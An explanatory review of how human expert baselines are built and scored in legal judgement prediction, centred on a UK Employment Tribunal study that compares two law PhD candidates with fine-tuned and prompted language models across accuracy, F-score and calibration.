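# Human expert predictions as a reference ceiling for language models on legal judgement

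## Why lawyers are asked to predict cases that courts have already decided

Legal judgement prediction is the task of stating how a court decided, or will decide, a case from a written description of it. Researchers set this task for computer programs, and increasingly for language models. The usual motive is practical. For example, a worker who knew the likely outcome of a claim before filing it could better decide whether to sue, settle or drop it. To judge a model's performance, researchers often give the same cases to people with legal training and mark both sets of answers in the same way. The experts' score is called the expert baseline. Some papers treat it as the level a model has to reach, and a few treat it as a level no model could exceed.

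Lawyers are asked to predict decided cases because a model's score is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a model predicts 55% of outcomes correctly. If courts reject 80 of every 100 appeals, that score is poor, because someone who predicts that every appeal will fail, without reading any of them, gets 80% right. Among the 33,158 employment claims that Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) collected for *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, the most common outcome was a loss for the claimant, at 48.8%, so 55% would be a modest gain over always predicting a loss. Both 80% and 48.8% are base rates. An outcome's base rate is the proportion of cases that end that way, which is also the score of anyone who always predicts it.

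The base rate gives a floor, but how far above it a good predictor could get depends on what the case descriptions contain. For example, a tribunal may throw out a claim because it arrived late, and if the summary leaves out the filing date, nobody can tell that from reading it. An accuracy of 55% might be close to the best possible on a set of cases like that, but it would be a poor result on clear-cut cases. Having lawyers predict the same cases helps show which situation applies, though imperfectly, since lawyers miss things too.

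Each case in such a test has an answer from the court, one from the expert and one from the model. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of UK employment tribunal decisions. In one of these cases, a lift engineer lost his job after freeing two trapped passengers without a safety barrier, and sued for unfair and wrongful dismissal. The expert and the model each read the same short statement of the facts and claims and pick an outcome. The tribunal ruled against the engineer, so "claimant loses" is the correct answer, even if the expert thinks he should have won.

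Lawyers are asked to predict decided cases because the court's outcome provides a correct answer against which to score both their predictions and the model's. Watson and colleagues told their lawyers, whom they called "silver" annotators, that a separate expert with the full judgment would supply the "gold" labels for marking both the lawyers and the models. One study can therefore use people with legal training both to read outcomes from judgments and to predict outcomes without seeing the judgments, but only the predictions make up the expert baseline.

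In much of machine learning, models are scored against human answers. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that this assumes the humans are better than any model trained on their labels. A model that disagrees with the human is marked wrong, even when the human made the mistake. Legal prediction avoids this problem because experts and models are both scored against the court's decision, so a model can get credit for cases the expert got wrong.

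### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

There is still something odd about the exercise. A lawyer who wants to know how a decided case ended can simply read the judgment, as Medvedeva and McBride (2023) remark in *Legal Judgment Prediction*. The oddity comes from the word "prediction", which covers several different jobs. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separated three of them:

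- **Outcome identification** means finding the verdict in the full text of a published judgment. The answer is on the page, and a keyword search is often enough.
- **Outcome-based categorisation** means sorting decided cases by how they ended, usually after somebody has cut the verdict out of the text.
- **Outcome forecasting** means stating how a court will decide, using only material that existed before the decision.

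Clients pay lawyers to forecast outcomes, and most researchers regard forecasting as the hardest of these tasks. Most expert baselines nonetheless rest on the categorisation of decided cases, largely because material for forecasting is scarce. Courts publish many judgments but rarely publish the papers that the parties filed. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg is a partial exception. When it asks a government to respond to a complaint, it publishes a summary of the applicant's version of the facts and its questions to the government. But the judgment often follows only years later, as Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. Researchers who asked lawyers to predict the outcomes of pending complaints would have to wait for those judgments before they could check the predictions, whereas the outcomes of decided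 cases are already known.

*Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task* (Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023), which tested students on Strasbourg judgments, gives a further reason for choosing decided cases. A judgment describes the case relatively completely, so when a participant gets it wrong, researchers can be more confident that the error comes from the participant's judgement rather than from gaps in the material. If experts or models do worse on early documents, the cause may be that these documents lack the judgment's clues to the outcome or that they omit facts that mattered to the court, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

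Completeness is a fair reason to use decided cases, but the facts in a judgment differ from the facts as they stood when the case began. Medvedeva and McBride describe how each side revises its account to answer the other, how witnesses depart from their earlier statements, and how the court then settles what happened and keeps only what bears on the legal rules it means to apply. Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* that staff at the Strasbourg court draft the facts section as the case proceeds and finalise it only after the court has reached its decision. Even with the verdict removed, a text written by people who knew the outcome can contain leakage, meaning clues to that outcome, which both experts and models may pick up.

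Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found that only 12 used data suitable for predicting a future one. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) says many of the rest "predict" a verdict from a text that includes it. This is too harsh on researchers who removed the verdict, though they were not forecasting either.

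Part of the trouble is that "predict" means different things in machine learning and in law. In machine learning, it means assigning a label to an example the model has not seen before, however old the example is. For lawyers, prediction concerns the future, and even then Medvedeva and McBride hesitate to use the word. Lawyers warn their clients that the law may change or that the court may not accept their account of events, and they seldom say just "win" or "lose". An expert baseline requires that one-word answer for every case, with no client to question. It measures something close to legal skill, though lawyers don't usually exercise that skill in this way.

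### Scoring a hundred appeals

The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of task. Suppose that 80 of 100 appeals fail and 20 succeed. One predictor answers "fails" every time, while an expert and a model each read the cases and predict the outcomes one by one. The numbers below are invented.

| Predictor | Successful appeals caught (of 20) | Failed appeals called successes (of 80) | Accuracy | Precision for "succeeds" | Recall for "succeeds" | F-score, both labels | MCC |
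|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "fails" | 0 | 0 | 80% | none | 0% | 0.71 | 0 |
| Expert | 12 | 12 | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Model | 18 | 22 | 76% | 45% | 90% | 0.78 | 0.51 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all answers that are right. The expert correctly predicts 12 successes and 68 failures, for a score of 80 out of 100. The predictor that has read nothing always predicts failure and also scores 80, because 80% of the cases fail, so accuracy alone shows no benefit from the expert's work.

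Base rates can also be hard to spot in a dataset. Santosh and colleagues noticed that a few articles of the European Convention on Human Rights account for a large part of their cases, and that once an applicant has alleged a breach of an article, the chance that the court found one can be very high. A model could do well on these cases by identifying the article involved, without assessing the complaint.

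*Precision* is the share of a predictor's "succeeds" answers that are correct. The expert gives that answer 24 times and is right 12 times, so precision is 50%. *Recall* is the share of successful appeals that the predictor identifies. The expert identifies 12 of 20, so recall is 60%. Xie and colleagues explain that for someone thinking of suing, precision matters more when litigation is expensive, because a false "you will win" leads to a costly defeat, while recall matters more when giving up a good claim would be the greater loss. They suggest that recall may be the better guide in the employment tribunal, which charges no fees and lets people represent themselves.

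The *F-score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low. The expert's F-score is 0.55 for "succeeds" and 0.87 for "fails". Xie and colleagues combine the two by weighting each label by how often it occurs, which gives 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.87, or about 0.81. This weighting favours the common label, so a predictor that always answers "fails" still gets 0.71. Watson and colleagues use macro-F1, which weights every label equally. That would lower the always-"fails" predictor to 0.44 and give the expert and the model 0.71 each. F-scores from the two studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

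The *Matthews correlation coefficient*, or MCC, runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. It uses all four possible prediction outcomes: true successes (TP), false successes (FP), true failures (TN) and missed successes (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The expert's MCC is (12 × 68 − 12 × 8) ÷ √(24 × 20 × 80 × 76), or 720 ÷ 1,708, which is 0.42. For the predictor that always answers "fails", TP and FP are both zero, so the numerator and denominator are also zero, and the MCC is set to 0 by convention. Its 80 correct answers don't raise its score, because they do nothing to separate the appeals that succeed from those that fail. Mumford and colleagues made MCC their main measure because 60% of the cases their participants reviewed had ended in a violation, which was enough to make plain accuracy misleading.

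The expert scores higher on accuracy and weighted F-score, but the model scores higher on MCC because it finds 18 of the 20 successful appeals, though it also raises more false alarms. Whether this model "beats the lawyer" therefore depends on the researchers' choice of metric, which they should make before they see the answers.

None of these measures assesses the reasoning behind a prediction. A model can reach the right outcome through invalid steps, as Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, and an expert can reach it by a lucky guess.

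### Reference point, target or upper limit

Researchers use the experts' score in different ways, often without saying which. The most modest use is as a **reference point** that helps readers interpret the model's score. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) calls human baselines vital for this purpose. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading AI benchmarks, gives full marks on this criterion only to benchmarks whose makers report the human score and explain how they obtained it. The scheme also includes a question about whether the humans were average people or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, accepts earlier models' scores as a reference point where no human baseline exists.

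The expert score can be read as a **target**, the level a model has to beat. *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026) starts from the premise that human crowds have so far forecast court decisions better than any algorithm, and sets out to change that. Reading the score as a target demands more of the study, because beating the experts means little if they had less time or information than the model, or if they were the wrong experts. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examines tests of language understanding and finds current claims of superhuman performance poorly grounded. It asks researchers to report how many people took part, what training and guidelines they had, and whether the human score is an average or a majority vote. Wei and colleagues likewise find that existing human baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure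 differences between human and model performance.

On the strongest reading, the expert score is an **upper limit** that no model could exceed on the task. Authors easily move from weaker readings to this one. For example, Xie and colleagues call their experts' score a "reference" in the body of the paper and an "upper bound" (their quotation marks) in the instructions to the experts.

The idea of a human ceiling comes from studies that use people's answers as the answer key. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates a bound by simulating 1,000 single participants from the collected human answers and averaging their agreement with the pooled answers. The reasoning is that a model should not be able to agree with the group more than a typical person does. The paper warns that a model may exceed the estimate, and this does happen. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026),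 under the heading "A human ceiling", an automated grader agrees with four human annotators slightly better, on average, than they agree with one another.

That reasoning does not directly apply when predictions are marked against court outcomes, because the experts' answers play no part in the marking. A model that correctly predicts the outcome of the lift engineer's case is marked correct even if the expert was wrong. To call the expert score an upper limit here, a researcher would have to show that the lawyers had used all the information in the description that bears on the outcome.

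## How one expert baseline was built: the UK Employment Tribunal study

Xie and colleagues published their study of the UK Employment Tribunal in September 2024. The tribunal decides disputes between workers and employers, such as claims of unfair dismissal, discrimination or unpaid wages. Two legal experts predicted its decisions with 69.3% accuracy, outperforming every model in the study. Their accuracy depended on their skill and on choices the researchers made before the experts saw any cases, such as which judgments to keep and how many outcomes to offer as answers.

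The tribunal's judgments are fairly easy to turn into a dataset. Ribeiro de Faria, Xie and Steffek (2024) note in *Automatic Information Extraction From Employment Tribunal Judgements Using Large Language Models* that the judgments contain no dissenting opinions, that a rule lists what each one must include, and that employment law is often more straightforward than the questions that reach the Supreme Court. But the tribunal never hears disputes that the parties settle through conciliation, so its decisions are not a representative sample of workplace disputes.

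### From 52,339 decisions to 1,371 test cases

The judgments came from the Cambridge Law Corpus, a research collection that holds 52,339 tribunal decisions from January 2011 to August 2023. Of these, 32,853 fill only one page. Many record little more than that a claimant withdrew or that an employer never replied, so Xie and colleagues left the one-page decisions out, which brought the collection down to 19,090. (The page counts in their appendix would leave 19,486, so roughly 400 more decisions dropped out along the way.)

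Removing one-page decisions is a crude way to filter out cases with too little information, but it mostly works. Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues had a legal expert check 260 tribunal decisions and mark which ones contained enough information for a prediction. Of the 97 decisions longer than a page, 85 did, compared with only 39 of the 163 one-page decisions. If that share, nearly a quarter, holds for all the one-page decisions, the filter removed almost 8,000 usable cases. A short decision doesn't always mean a simple dispute, because a tribunal can give its reasons aloud at the hearing, in which case it puts them in writing only if a party asks within 14 days.

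A full judgment states the outcome, so the researchers needed a version without it. They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4-turbo to extract eight items from each judgment, including the facts, the claims, the reasons and an outcome label. The predictors received only the facts and claims. GPT-4-turbo found no substantial facts or claims in about 4,500 judgments. The researchers dropped these and split the remaining 14,582 cases into 11,838 for training models, 1,373 for validation and 1,371 for the test.

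In one of the cases that Xie and colleagues print in full, a business adviser had worked for a company since April 2007. His employment passed to a second company in April 2015, and two months later he was made redundant, aged 70. The summary gives his eight complete years of service and his pay of £496 a week, and mentions that both companies were insolvent. He claimed only a redundancy payment. The predictor has to choose an outcome from this summary, and the correct answer is "claimant wins". The case is easy because age, complete years of service and weekly pay are used to calculate a statutory redundancy payment, so a lawyer might well suspect that the judge had upheld the claim and calculated the payment.

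The summaries in the test set are short, averaging 88 words for the facts and 34 for the claims. Steffek and Xie (2024), in *How can we… use AI to predict the outcome of court cases?*, contrast these neat paragraphs with the emails, contracts, memories of events and sometimes thousands of files that lawyers and parties have in real life. The expert baseline therefore measures how well a specialist can predict from about 120 words.

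The baseline also depends on how well GPT-4 summarised the decisions. In the check of 260 decisions, which used an earlier version of GPT-4, the legal expert accepted 94.2% of the facts sections and 98.1% of the claims sections. Among the 124 decisions suitable for prediction, the expert accepted only 91.9% of the facts sections, so about one in twelve contained an error or a serious gap. The expert also accepted facts sections that left out a procedural event, such as a claimant failing to turn up, even when that event decided the case. That is reasonable for readers who want to know what happened at the workplace, but the omission can make the outcome impossible to predict.

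The claims shown to the predictors may also have included some that were already settled. A tribunal often issues several judgments in one dispute, and Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tended to list claims that an earlier judgment had decided. They fixed this by adding an instruction to leave such claims out, but the extraction prompt that Xie and colleagues print does not include it. If GPT-4 listed settled claims here too, some predictors read about the whole dispute when the tribunal had only the rest of it to decide.

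### The answer key, the experts and the models

Predictors chose between four labels: "claimant wins", "claimant loses", "claimant partly wins" and "other". A claimant partly wins by succeeding on some claims and failing on others, or by getting only part of the money. "Other" covers decisions that don't make sense as a win or a loss, such as an order to collect more evidence. A PhD candidate in law labelled the test cases by hand after reading each full judgment. The resulting answer key has 437 wins, 618 losses, 305 partial wins and 11 others.

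The training cases kept the labels that GPT-4-turbo had given them, which put the trained models at a small disadvantage. In the 260-decision check, GPT-4 got about 23 outcome labels wrong, and 16 of those were withdrawn claims that it labelled "other" and the expert counted as losses. The same error seems to occur throughout the larger dataset. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) uses a nearly identical collection of 14,610 cases, most of which presumably still carry GPT-4-turbo's labels, and 4.8% of them are "other", compared with 0.8% in the hand-labelled test set. A model trained on GPT-4-turbo's labels will therefore predict "other" too often when tested on the hand-labelled cases.

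The two experts were PhD candidates who specialised in UK employment law, and a law professor supervised them. Each worked separately and predicted all 1,371 test cases from the same facts and claims that the models received. The published expert score is the average of their two scores, so it shows how well one such expert does. The pair might have scored differently if they had combined their answers.

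Xie and colleagues compared the experts with four models. They fine-tuned two small language models from Google, BERT (110 million parameters) and T5 (220 million), by training them further on the 11,838 training cases. They did not fine-tune GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, which are much larger general-purpose models from OpenAI, but gave them prompts with zero, two or five solved examples. The researchers picked these examples at random or from cases that shared one of the tribunal's 54 subject codes, such as "unfair dismissal" or "equal pay".

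These models all date from 2018 to 2024, so the gap between them and the experts is weak evidence of how experts compare with the models of late 2026.

### A gap of 19% or 11 points

The scores on the four-label task were as follows. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the table gives the version with the highest F-score.

| Predictor | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.1% | 0.276 |
| Always "claimant loses" | 45.1% | 0.280 |
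| BERT, fine-tuned | 44.6% | 0.427 |
| GPT-3.5, five examples on similar subjects | 54.9% | 0.550 |
| GPT-4, two examples on similar subjects | 54.0% | 0.551 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 62.4% | 0.564 |
| Experts, average of two | 69.3% | 0.672 |

Xie and colleagues describe the experts' F-score as 19.1% higher than T5's, and Sargeant and Steffek, in *Benchmarking Case Outcome Prediction for the UK Employment Tribunal*, repeat the figure as approximately 19%. Both figures are correct as relative gaps, since the experts' 0.672 is 1.191 times T5's 0.564. On the F-score's own scale, the experts lead by 0.108, or 10.8 points. On accuracy they lead by only 6.9 points, so the average expert got about 95 more of the 1,371 cases right than T5 did. Reading "19% higher" as 19 more correct answers in every hundred would overstate the lead in accuracy almost threefold.

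The row for always answering "claimant loses" follows from the label counts, since 618 of 1,371 is 45.1%. That strategy beats BERT on accuracy, but BERT's F-score is far higher than the strategy's 0.280 because BERT correctly identifies some cases in every category. BERT recognised only about one in five losses. It also answered "other" about 140 times, when that was the correct label for only 11 cases, as one would expect given how freely GPT-4-turbo used the label in the training data.

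The experts' 69.3% is 24 points above the same base rate. That is a good result from 120 words of text, though they were still wrong on about three cases in ten.

Solved examples helped the larger models only a little. GPT-3.5's F-score rose from 0.525 with no examples to 0.550 with five on similar subjects. GPT-4 scored 0.549 with no examples and 0.551 at best, and two random examples lowered its score to 0.530. GPT-4 was barely ahead of GPT-3.5, and both scored below a 220-million-parameter model trained on thousands of tribunal cases.

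### Results by label

The overall scores don't show how differently the predictors behaved. Xie and colleagues report precision and recall for each label, which give a rough estimate of how often each predictor gave each answer. Multiplying recall by the number of cases with that label gives the number of correct answers, and dividing that by precision gives the number of times the predictor chose the label. The counts below are rounded to the nearest ten, and those for the experts are averages.

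| Outcome | Actual cases | Experts: F-score | Experts: times chosen | T5: F-score | T5: times chosen | GPT-4: F-score | GPT-4: times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant wins | 437 | 0.708 | 570 | 0.650 | 530 | 0.639 | 520 |
| Claimant loses | 618 | 0.802 | 630 | 0.734 | 810 | 0.554 | 340 |
| Claimant partly wins | 305 | 0.391 | 170 | 0.117 | 40 | 0.431 | 460 |
| Other | 11 | 0 | few | 0 | 0 | 0.133 | 50 |

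The experts were good at predicting losses. They predicted about as many as there were, and 79% of those predictions were correct. They were much worse at distinguishing full wins from partial ones, and seem to have predicted a full win when in doubt.

T5 found only about 20 of the 305 partial wins and predicted "claimant loses" about 810 times. Predicting losses this often works reasonably well for accuracy, because partial wins are hard to spot and losses are common. T5 even recognised a larger share of the losses than the experts did, 84.6% against 81.2%, because it predicted so many. Missing most of one label lowers the F-score more than it lowers accuracy, so the experts' lead is larger on the F-score. More than half of their 10.8-point F-score lead comes from partial wins.

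GPT-4 beat the experts on partial wins, with an F-score of 0.431 against 0.391. Xie and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an ability to handle more complex litigation, with several claims or parties. In conference slides from July 2026, *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction*, Steffek (2026) goes further and lists as a result that AI does better than humans on complex cases, meaning those labelled "partly wins" or "other".

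GPT-4's F-score on partial wins was 0.04 higher than the experts', but that lead could easily come from a greater willingness to guess. GPT-4 predicted a partial win about 460 times and was right in 36% of those cases, while the experts predicted one about 170 times and were right in 55%. GPT-4 caught more partial wins mainly because it predicted them so much more often, and as a result it recognised only 43% of the losses. Neither GPT-4 nor the experts did well on partial wins. Answering "claimant partly wins" for every case would give an F-score of 0.364 on that label, not far below the experts' 0.391.

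GPT-4's lead on "other" is even weaker. Both experts missed all 11 cases. GPT-4 found four of them, but it also wrongly labelled about 45 cases as "other".

### Merging full and partial wins

Xie and colleagues rescored the same predictions with full and partial wins merged into one label, to see how much the distinction mattered. The experts' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 81.2%, and their F-score rose to 0.810. T5's accuracy rose to 71.8%, GPT-3.5's to 69.9%, GPT-4's to 67.5% and BERT's to 58.9%.

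The experts' answers were the same, but merging the labels meant that about 160 of each expert's errors no longer counted. Part of the rise in accuracy also comes from the question becoming easier. With the labels merged, 742 of the 1,371 cases are wins of some kind, which raises the base rate from 45.1% to 54.1%. The experts' margin over the base rate grew from 24 points to 27, much less than their accuracy did.

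The merged score may be more useful to someone deciding whether to sue. When an expert predicted a full win, the claimant got one 63% of the time. When an expert predicted a full or partial win, the claimant won at least something 83% of the time.

When the merged test counted full and partial wins as one outcome, GPT-4's F-score rose less than any other predictor's, from 0.551 to 0.663, and was lower than those of T5 and GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 misclassified so many losses as full or partial wins. This also counts against the idea that GPT-4 was better at complex cases, since a model that was good at predicting mixed results might be expected to hold up well once the split between full and partial wins stopped mattering.

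The same experts reading the same cases can thus produce a baseline of 69% or 81%, depending on how the outcomes are labelled. Expert scores will tend to be higher in a study with only two outcomes, "wins" and "loses", than in one with four, and the difference doesn't show which experts were better.

### Why the experts got cases wrong

The average expert missed about 420 cases. Based on the recall figures, about 210 of these were partial wins, 115 were losses, 80 were full wins and 11 were "other". Xie and colleagues offer several explanations, some stronger than others.

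A tribunal often decides a dispute in stages. In a disability discrimination case, it may first rule on whether the claimant is disabled, and only later on whether the employer discriminated. A claimant can win the first ruling and lose the second. The extracted facts and claims don't always show which ruling to predict, so an expert who correctly foresees that the discrimination claim will fail is marked wrong if the judgment covered only disability and the claimant won. This probably lowered the scores of both experts and models, though the study doesn't report how many cases were affected.

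The researchers also attribute some errors to cases where the tribunal made a procedural decision but the predictor expected a ruling on the substance. They say such cases belong under "other", but only 11 test cases carry that label, so this can explain at most 11 of the 420 errors.

Procedural endings are much more common than the "other" label suggests. Sójka and colleagues used a language model to sort the cases in their version of the dataset by how they ended. In 2,810 of 14,610 cases (19%), the tribunal never reached the merits. For example, it rejected 731 claims as out of time and struck out 579 because the claimant had stopped pursuing them. If the test set had the same share, it would contain about 260 such cases. Only 11 are labelled "other", so nearly all the rest presumably count as losses.

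It is hard to say how many errors such cases caused. The experts missed only about 115 losses in total, so if there were about 250 procedural losses, they must have predicted many of them correctly, perhaps because the missed deadline or strike-out application appeared in the summary.

The third explanation, missing facts, therefore looks like the most important one after the difficulty of partial wins. Xie and colleagues give the example of an application for legal costs, which depends on how the parties behaved during the case, something a summary of the workplace dispute may not cover. Another example is undefended claims, which a judge can decide on the available material under the tribunal's rule 21 if the employer has not responded in time. The lack of a defence is about the most useful fact a predictor could have. Among the 260 decisions that Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues checked,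 26 applied this rule, and GPT-4 mentioned it in the facts section for only 9 of them. Many of the rule 21 decisions were probably one-page decisions of the kind that the later study dropped, but Sójka and colleagues still count 1,307 default judgments in their version of the dataset, about 9% of all cases.

The models lacked the same facts, so the comparison between experts and models is still fair in this respect. But nobody who read only the summary could have closed the whole gap between 69% and 100%, and the study provides no way to tell how much of it they could have closed.

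Xie and colleagues stress that all their scores are baselines, and that the experts might have predicted better with more time and research. Yet their instructions to the experts used the phrase "upper bound". Xie and colleagues also expected the models to improve, and they have. Sójka and colleagues reached a weighted F-score of 0.756 with a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma-4, above the experts' 0.672, although they used different test cases and also told the model who the judge was. Watson and colleagues asked law PhD students to predict the outcomes of individual claims from the same tribunal, and found that even simple trained models outscored the students.

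## What the experts are told, and what the model is told

Two lawyers can agree on what will happen in a case and still give different answers. Suppose both expect a worker to drop a claim for unpaid wages before the hearing. One answers "claimant loses", because the worker gets nothing, and the other answers "other", because nobody will rule on the claim. One of them will be marked wrong. A good briefing prevents this by specifying whose side to take, what each label means, how to label awkward cases, whether to answer when unsure, and how to record doubt.

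Xie and colleagues publish the instructions they gave their two tribunal experts and the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so readers can compare them. Many researchers publish much less. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks, mostly tests of how well models answer questions about images. Of the 49 that reported a human baseline, only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

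### Defining a win, a loss and everything else

The tribunal experts chose labels from a dropdown menu in a spreadsheet. They labelled every case from the claimant's side, and in an appeal they treated the appellant as the claimant. A withdrawn claim counted as a loss because it had not succeeded, which settles the disagreement between the two lawyers above.

The instructions give two examples of a partial win. In one, a claimant asks for £100 in damages and will probably get £50. In the other, a claimant asks for £100 in wages and £100 in damages and will probably get only the wages. The experts could also infer a partial win from something other than the amounts.

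"Other" needed the most explanation, because the label depended on what the claimant had asked for. An order to collect more evidence was "other" if the claimant had asked for payment, but a win if the claimant had asked for that order. If some claims in a case ended in a win or a loss and another ended in "other", the experts were told to ignore the "other" part.

One confusing example puts an application struck out for lack of jurisdiction under "other", on the basis that this does not finally resolve the claim. But the answer key seems to count most strike-outs as losses, so an expert who followed the example literally would have lost marks. The experts rarely chose "other", so the example probably had little effect on their scores.

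Watson and colleagues avoided this problem in their later study of the same tribunal by writing matching guides for the experts and for the person who made the answer key. Both guides count strike-outs, late claims and withdrawals as losses. The experts predicted individual claims, so the study didn't need a "partly wins" label. The claimant who gets the wages but not the damages now has one win and one loss. The guides don't cover the claimant who gets £50 out of £100, but this is presumably a win. Watson and colleagues also told the experts to expect to spend about a minute and a half on each claim, so the baseline measures experts' quick opinions. At that pace, the 1,180 rows of the spreadsheet would take nearly 30 hours.

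Both guides from Watson and colleagues also count a settlement as a loss, which is questionable because people who settle often get some money. *ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) instead counts every settlement as a win for the plaintiff. It covers US class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of a large group, and settlements make up 5,234 of its roughly 5,290 wins. An expert who foresaw every outcome in these cases but used the tribunal study's definition would get almost every win wrong.

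### The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Xie and colleagues' prompt is much shorter than the experts' instructions. It asks the model to act as a legal assistant, predict the most likely outcome and answer with one of the four labels.

| Point to settle | Instructions to the experts | Prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose side to take | The claimant's, or the appellant's in an appeal | Only what the label names imply |
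| Withdrawn claim | Claimant loses | No rule |
| "Partly wins" | Part of the money, or some of several claims | No definition |
| "Other" | Outcomes that are not about winning or losing | The same, and results that "cannot be predicted" |
| Unsure of the answer | Choose a label and tick a box | Choose a label |

The experts' instructions and the model's prompt both mention results that cannot be predicted when they describe "other", but only the experts' instructions add, in brackets, that this does not cover the expert's own uncertainty. A model could therefore reasonably answer "other" whenever a summary gave too little information.

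GPT-4 seems to have overused the label "other". It chose the label about 49 times (4 correct answers ÷ its precision of 0.082), when 11 cases merited it. GPT-3.5, given the same wording, chose it about 35 times and was right 5 times. Xie and colleagues did not rerun the models with the experts' definition, so it's unclear how many of these answers were due to the wording.

Even so, the wording can't explain much of GPT-4's deficit. GPT-4 wrongly answered "other" in about 45 cases, or 3.3% of the test set. If it had got all of these right, its accuracy would have risen from 54.0% to 57.3%, still far below the experts' 69.3%.

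The missing definition of "partly wins" could matter more, since GPT-4 predicted far too many partial wins. Solved examples in the prompt might have shown what the label meant, but the best-scoring version of GPT-4 had only two, and neither was necessarily a partial win. GPT-4-turbo had labelled those examples using an extraction prompt that defines none of the four labels.

Merging full and partial wins gives a rough check on how much this mattered. When Xie and colleagues did so, GPT-4 trailed the experts in accuracy by 13.7 points instead of 15.3. Confusion between full and partial wins therefore explains little of the gap, though a clear definition might also have stopped GPT-4 from predicting partial wins in cases the claimant lost.

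The unequal briefings also weaken Steffek's conclusion that AI does better than humans on complex cases, because that conclusion rests on two labels that the researchers explained differently to the experts and the models.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers should report any differences between the human test and the model's. In the tribunal study, the simplest fix would have been to paste the experts' instructions into the prompt. The conditions would still have differed, because the experts could ask their supervisor questions as they worked and the models could not.

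### Cases the experts doubted

The tribunal experts had to choose a label for every case, however unsure they were. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) calls this forced prediction, as opposed to selective prediction, where predictors may decline some cases. Declining is sensible in legal practice, but it makes scores hard to compare, because a predictor who skips the hard cases will look better than one who attempts them all.

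Experts also ticked a "low confidence" box if their confidence in an answer was below 50%. With four labels, even the most likely one can easily fall below 50%. For example, an expert might put the chance of a full win at 40%, a partial win at 30%, a loss at 25% and "other" at 5%. The expert should then answer "claimant wins" and tick the box.

Xie and colleagues scored all the predictors again on the cases the experts had found hard. The last column shows how many points of accuracy each one lost.

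| Predictor | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, low-confidence cases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, average of two | 69.3% | 47.7% | 21.6 |
| T5 | 62.4% | 53.5% | 8.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 45.5% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | 54.0% | 46.5% | 7.5 |
| BERT | 44.6% | 44.3% | 0.3 |

The experts were supposed to tick the box when they thought they were more likely wrong than right. They seem to have used it properly, since they were wrong slightly more often than right on the cases where they ticked it. T5 and both GPT models also did clearly worse on these cases, so the experts' doubts reflected something about the cases as well as gaps in their own knowledge.

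T5 beats the experts on hard cases in the table, but the cases counted as hard were the ones the experts were unsure about. Suppose an expert and a model each get 70 of 100 cases right. The expert marks 20 cases as uncertain and gets 10 of them right. If the model's errors are spread evenly, it gets 14 of those 20 right and appears better at hard cases. On the other 80, the expert gets 60 right and the model 56. If the researchers had instead picked the 20 cases where the model was least sure, the expert would probably have scored higher on them. A fairer test would choose hard cases by something that doesn't depend on either one's confidence, such as the number of claims.

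The paper also doesn't give the number of low-confidence cases or explain how it treated a case that only one of the two experts had ticked. If there were few low-confidence cases, T5's 5.8-point lead could be due to chance.

The spreadsheet also had a notes column, where the experts were to write "insufficient facts" if a summary contained too little to base a prediction on. A count of those notes would have helped show how many of the experts' errors came from missing information, but Xie and colleagues don't report one. Watson and colleagues replaced the tick-box with a yes-or-no question for every claim, asking whether the facts contained anything relevant to the prediction. The answers are easier to count than free-text notes, but they no longer record how sure the expert was.

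### Confidence ratings and calibration error

Semo and colleagues asked experts to predict whether the plaintiff would win or lose each of 200 class actions and to rate their confidence from 1 (very unsure) to 5 (very sure). The experts were right in 53% of all cases and in 60% of those where they rated their confidence 4 or 5.

This is only weak evidence that the experts knew when they were right. They gave a confidence of 4 or 5 to only 45 cases and got 27 of them (60%) right, compared with 80 of the other 155 (52%). With so few confident answers, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. In 33 of the 45 cases they predicted that the plaintiff would win, and only 18 of those predictions were correct.

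Semo and colleagues' model, a version of Longformer (a language model for long documents), scored 63% on all the cases and 67% on the same 45. This time the selection favoured the experts, because they felt sure about these cases, but the model still got three more right than they did.

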